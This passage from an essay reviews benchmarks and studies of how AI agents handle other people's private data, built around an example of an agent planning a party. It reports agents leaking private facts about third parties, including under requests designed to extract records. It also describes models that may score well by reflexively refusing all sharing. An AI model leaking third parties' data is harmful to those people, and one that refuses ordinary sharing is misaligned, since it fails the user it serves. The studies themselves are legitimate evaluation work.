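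The test has nine questions about each story, in five wordings. Seven cover the facts, such as who is sending the data, who else is affected, and what a recipient could learn about them. Another is whether several people co-own the data, and the last is whether sharing it would be appropriate. Two language models marked the answers separately. The eight models tested were six sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1, all openly available and from 2024.

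Six of the eight models scored above 90% at recognising that people co-owned the data. The models did much worse at naming the secondary subjects, with seven scoring below 74% and the larger Llama model scoring about 80%. Larger models didn't always do better, since the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did better than the one with 72 billion.

Many of the wrong answers were partly right. About a third of the largest Qwen model's answers left out some of the secondary subjects or added people who didn't belong, and these seem to account for most of its errors. Marking them wrong is fair, because an agent that forgets one of three affected people has done nothing for that person. The number of secondary subjects made almost no difference to the overall scores, but no story had more than five, while Ana's address book has 400 people.

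Five of the eight models scored below 77% on whether sharing was appropriate when Llama graded them. When Qwen graded them, four of the five were still below 77% and the other scored 77.3%. The three largest Qwen models scored between 88% and 96%.

### What the scores can't tell us

Every story in IDP-Bench describes information being shared in a way that violates a privacy norm, so when the test asks whether the sharing is appropriate, the right answer is always "no". A model that objected to all sharing would get full marks on that question, but it would be useless to Ana because it would never tell the caterer about a nut allergy. The question about co-ownership has a similar weakness because the right answer is always "yes".

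Reviewers raised this worry, and Hussain and colleagues tried to address it. They reasoned that if a model judges sharing by thinking about the other people affected, it should judge better in stories where it can name them. When Llama did the marking, the models judged appropriateness correctly 76.9% of the time overall, and only slightly more often, 77.3%, in stories where they named the secondary subjects correctly in all five wordings. They were right 82.9% of the time in stories where they always identified what the secondary subjects stood to lose. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the models may be drawing on a general awareness of privacy norms, but a habit of saying "no" to anything that sounds private would produce much the same numbers.

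Another concern is that Qwen2.5-72B wrote the stories, checked them, took the test and marked half the results. Hussain and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a second, smaller set, and 17 of its stories passed their checks. The average score over all nine questions barely changed, from 74.8% to 73.4%, and the models finished in nearly the same order. They conclude that the main results don't depend on which model wrote the stories. That seems right for the overall ranking, but the scores for appropriateness changed a great deal:

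| Model and size in billions of parameters | Right about appropriateness, 97 original stories | Right about appropriateness, 17 stories by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 64.9% | 17 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 68.5% | 16 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 60.4% | 14 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 88.0% | 16 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 93.4% | 16 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 | 91.1% | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 73.6% | 16 of 17 |
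| Llama 3.1, 70 | 74.8% | 16 of 17 |

The finding that most models struggle with appropriateness did not hold in the second set, though 17 stories in a single wording are too few to prove much. The smallest model called the sharing inappropriate in all 17 stories and never identified the data as co-owned, which is what one would expect if it answered "no" to both questions regardless of the story.

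A better version of the test would pair each story with a similar one in which sharing is fine, so that a model had to tell them apart. It could also ask about consent directly, for instance whether the sender's agreement covers the other people in a photo. None of the nine questions does this. Because the models only answer questions, the test can't show what they would do with access to someone's email. Hussain and colleagues say they are working on a version in which models act.

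### Tests in which agents act

In *AgentSocialBench*, Wang and Jiang (2026) tested eight models as agents carrying out tasks for imaginary users in more than 300 scenarios. The models, which include GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are newer than those in IDP-Bench. Each user has several agents that know different things about her. In one scenario, a health agent must tell a social agent what the user can eat at a group dinner without revealing her diagnosis. Wang and Jiang counted a leak whenever an agent stated or hinted at a private fact.

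Without any instructions about privacy, agents working for the same user leaked between 40% (GPT-5 Mini) and 67% (Kimi K2.5) of the private facts. When an agent dealt with another person on its user's behalf, it leaked between 21% and 30%. The higher figures are less alarming than they look, because a diagnosis that passes from Ana's health agent to her social agent hasn't reached anyone else yet. But the social agent could then pass it to the caterer.

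Wang and Jiang also measured whether the agents finished their tasks, so a model couldn't do well by staying silent. GPT-5 Mini leaked the least between a user's own agents but completed only 68% of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94% and leaked 50%. Wang and Jiang conclude that more capable models leak more, but the pattern doesn't always hold, since Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked more than Sonnet 4.6 and finished far fewer tasks.

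Telling the agents to be discreet didn't reliably help. Some instructions included vague phrases to use in place of sensitive facts, and these could lead an agent to mention a subject it would otherwise have left out. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox. One suggested replacement for a cancer diagnosis is "has some health considerations that limit activity". A caterer who read that would learn that a guest was ill, but not what food the guest needed.

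The scenarios mostly test whether agents protect the user's own secrets. In those closest to Ana's party, one agent gathers information from several people, such as a personnel coordinator who collects job candidates' salary expectations and mustn't tell one candidate another's. Leakage in these scenarios ranged from 6% to 20%, with wide margins of error. Even there, each private fact belongs to one user, and the rule is that agents may disclose what that user has authorised. If the cousin's diagnosis counted as part of Ana's profile, an agent that forwarded it with Ana's approval would have followed the rule. The benchmark assumes that the user's permission is enough, so it can't help settle whose permission counts.

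Another test, CIMemories (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), examines what models do with facts they remember from earlier conversations. It uses ten invented users, with more than 100 facts about each. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it pairs these facts with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, and labels each fact as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. A model therefore has to tell the two apart, which IDP-Bench doesn't require. Hussain and colleagues report violation rates of up to 69%, which grew as the model carried out more tasks for the same user. *Privacy Collapse* adds that training a model to be more helpful can make this worse. Such a model might mention a family inheritance dispute in a visa application.

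*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that much of the published CIMemories dataset lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce, and that many of the memories make sense only together. For example, a memory may mention "his girlfriend" when only an earlier one explains who "he" is. A real agent's memory could have the same flaw. If Ana's agent stored "is having chemotherapy" without the cousin's name or her request for secrecy, it couldn't later link the treatment to the cousin or honor her request.

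### When the recipient is another agent

Many of the companies that Ana's agent deals with may soon use agents too. The invitation service's agent, for example, might ask hers for the guests' details. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) investigated whether models are less careful when the recipient is another agent. In earlier work they had found far more leakage between agents (68.8%) than in messages to people (27.2%), but the messages also differed in format and in the systems that sent them. This time they gave four models the same confidential records and privacy policy, and changed only the description of who was asking.

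The records were about patients, clients, witnesses and employees, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing how models handle other people's information. On average, the models leaked personal data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient appeared to be a person and 94.8% when it appeared to be an AI agent. The difference was greatest for health records, where leakage rose from 59% to 83%.

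These rates are so high because El Yagoubi and colleagues designed the requests to extract private data. With ordinary requests, the models leaked it in only 12% of cases. The experiment therefore mainly shows what happens when somebody is already trying to get the records. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now. A follow-up on Llama 3.3, which had shown the largest increase, found no reliable effect.

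It is also unclear whether the models revealed more because the recipient was an agent. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran another version in which GPT-4o wrote to a human software engineer. On average it revealed 4.2 pieces of data to an ordinary person, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to an agent, and the difference between the last two is not statistically significant. Perhaps any technical setting makes a model reveal more. The effect also nearly vanished when the models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data. Since agents often communicate in such formats, the effect might be small in practice.

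Each of these tests examines only one part of an agent's work. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. So nobody has yet tested the case that matters for Ana, whose agent has access to her mail, photographs, contacts and bank account and must keep the same information confidential across all of them.

### How assistants come to involve other people

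*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that companies designed for one user but that came to affect other people. It identifies 118 risks. Some arose because a family or a group of colleagues shared an assistant, and others because an assistant wrote to people on its user's behalf. In one case, two users had never knowingly shared anything, but the software stored data from their separate sessions in the same place without keeping it apart.

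People can also become involved without using or hearing from an assistant. A microphone or camera may pick them up, or the user's files may mention them. Chen and colleagues counted 123 roles that other people played across the 118 risks. Only eight belonged to people whose information was simply in the user's data, as the aunt's is in Ana's mail. These figures count what researchers have studied, not how often each thing happens. The figure of eight probably understates the problem, because anybody who connects an agent to an inbox exposes everyone who has written to them.

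An agent can put such people at risk by combining facts that are harmless separately, as with a series of payments. Even if the cousin had never mentioned her illness, an agent might still guess it from several cancelled lunches, a hospital's address in a shared calendar and a question about soft cheese.

Researchers had built or tested remedies for only 32 of the 118 risks. Another 70 had only proposed remedies, and the remaining 16 had none. About half of the studies were preprints, which other researchers may not have reviewed, so some of the tested remedies may work less well than they seemed to.

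### Asking the user

The most familiar remedy is a permission prompt. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data the assistant requested, participants could choose to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. A quarter of the requests included data that the task didn't need, and participants saw a warning that this could happen.

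Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary. When they mistakenly thought that data was needed, they shared it 78% of the time. Even when they could see that it wasn't needed, they refused only 62.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues had just asked them how much they cared about privacy, to make them more careful, so people in a hurry may do worse.

Participants declined to share a child's name 65% of the time, compared with 46% for social security numbers. Wu and colleagues count refusing to share the name as an error when the task needed it, though they add that a made-up name would often have worked as well. This result is more encouraging than the pizza experiment, in which students gave away friends' email addresses, but parents' caution about children may not extend to other relatives or coworkers.

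To reduce the number of prompts users have to answer, Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicts what each user would decide. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. A program that always shared would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any record of a user's past decisions, the model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. With a full record it did clearly better, but it still approved about 15% of the requests that users had refused.

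Both the prompts and the predictions concern the user's decision. Participants had no option to ask the person whom the data were about.

A prompt could still help the cousin if it showed Ana what was at stake. "Share message with caterer?" is easy to approve quickly, but "This message mentions your cousin's cancer treatment. Send it to the caterer?" would make most people stop. Hussain and colleagues cite research by Franz and Benlian (2022), who found that people disclose less about others when they are more aware of the consequences. To write the better prompt, though, an agent has to work out who else is affected and how, and the models tested in IDP-Bench had difficulty identifying who was affected.

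### Leaving information out, or asking the person it concerns

Chen and colleagues review several tested remedies that keep other people's information from going where it shouldn't. Some systems recognise the user's voice and discard what bystanders say. Others remove sensitive details before storing anything, keep private memories apart from shared ones, or check the recipient and purpose before disclosing a fact. One system for camera headsets crops the surroundings out of its pictures and asks the user to confirm before it uploads them.

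Withholding details can make consent unnecessary, though it doesn't obtain anyone's consent. If the caterer never receives the cousin's diagnosis, the cousin has nothing to complain about. This is also the only practical approach for most of Ana's 400 contacts, and it protects people whom an agent would never get around to asking. But it depends on the software withholding the right details, and the cousin can't check whether it did.

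Chen and colleagues would like assistants to go further and keep each piece of information linked to the person it concerns, even after summarising it or combining it with something else. Ana's agent could then record that the diagnosis was her cousin's and that the cousin had told only Ana. But Chen and colleagues warn that this means storing more data about identifiable people for longer. An agent that recorded everyone's wishes would have a file on each person, like the pages that Muse's instructions describe. The cousin might prefer an agent that used her message to plan the menu and then deleted it.

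Most remedies that involve the other person directly are still proposals. Chen and colleagues found suggestions for asking people's consent when a device records them, showing them when it is recording, and letting them opt out. An opt-out lets people who know about it refuse, but getting their consent would require asking them and waiting for an answer.

Too many requests from an agent can also burden the people who have to answer. Chen and colleagues mention a study that warned of this with workplace agents that gather information from coworkers. An agent should therefore leave out whatever information it can and ask only about the rest, such as whether the caterer may have the cousin's name so he can bring her a separate plate.

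Ana's agent must also ask the cousin privately. In one of Wang and Jiang's scenarios, relatives plan a birthday party in a group chat, and one of them has lost their job and the others mustn't find out. In group chats like this, the agents leaked between 16% and 30% of the private facts. If Ana's agent asked in the family chat whether the cousin's treatment still ruled out soft cheese, it would reveal the treatment to everyone before she could answer.
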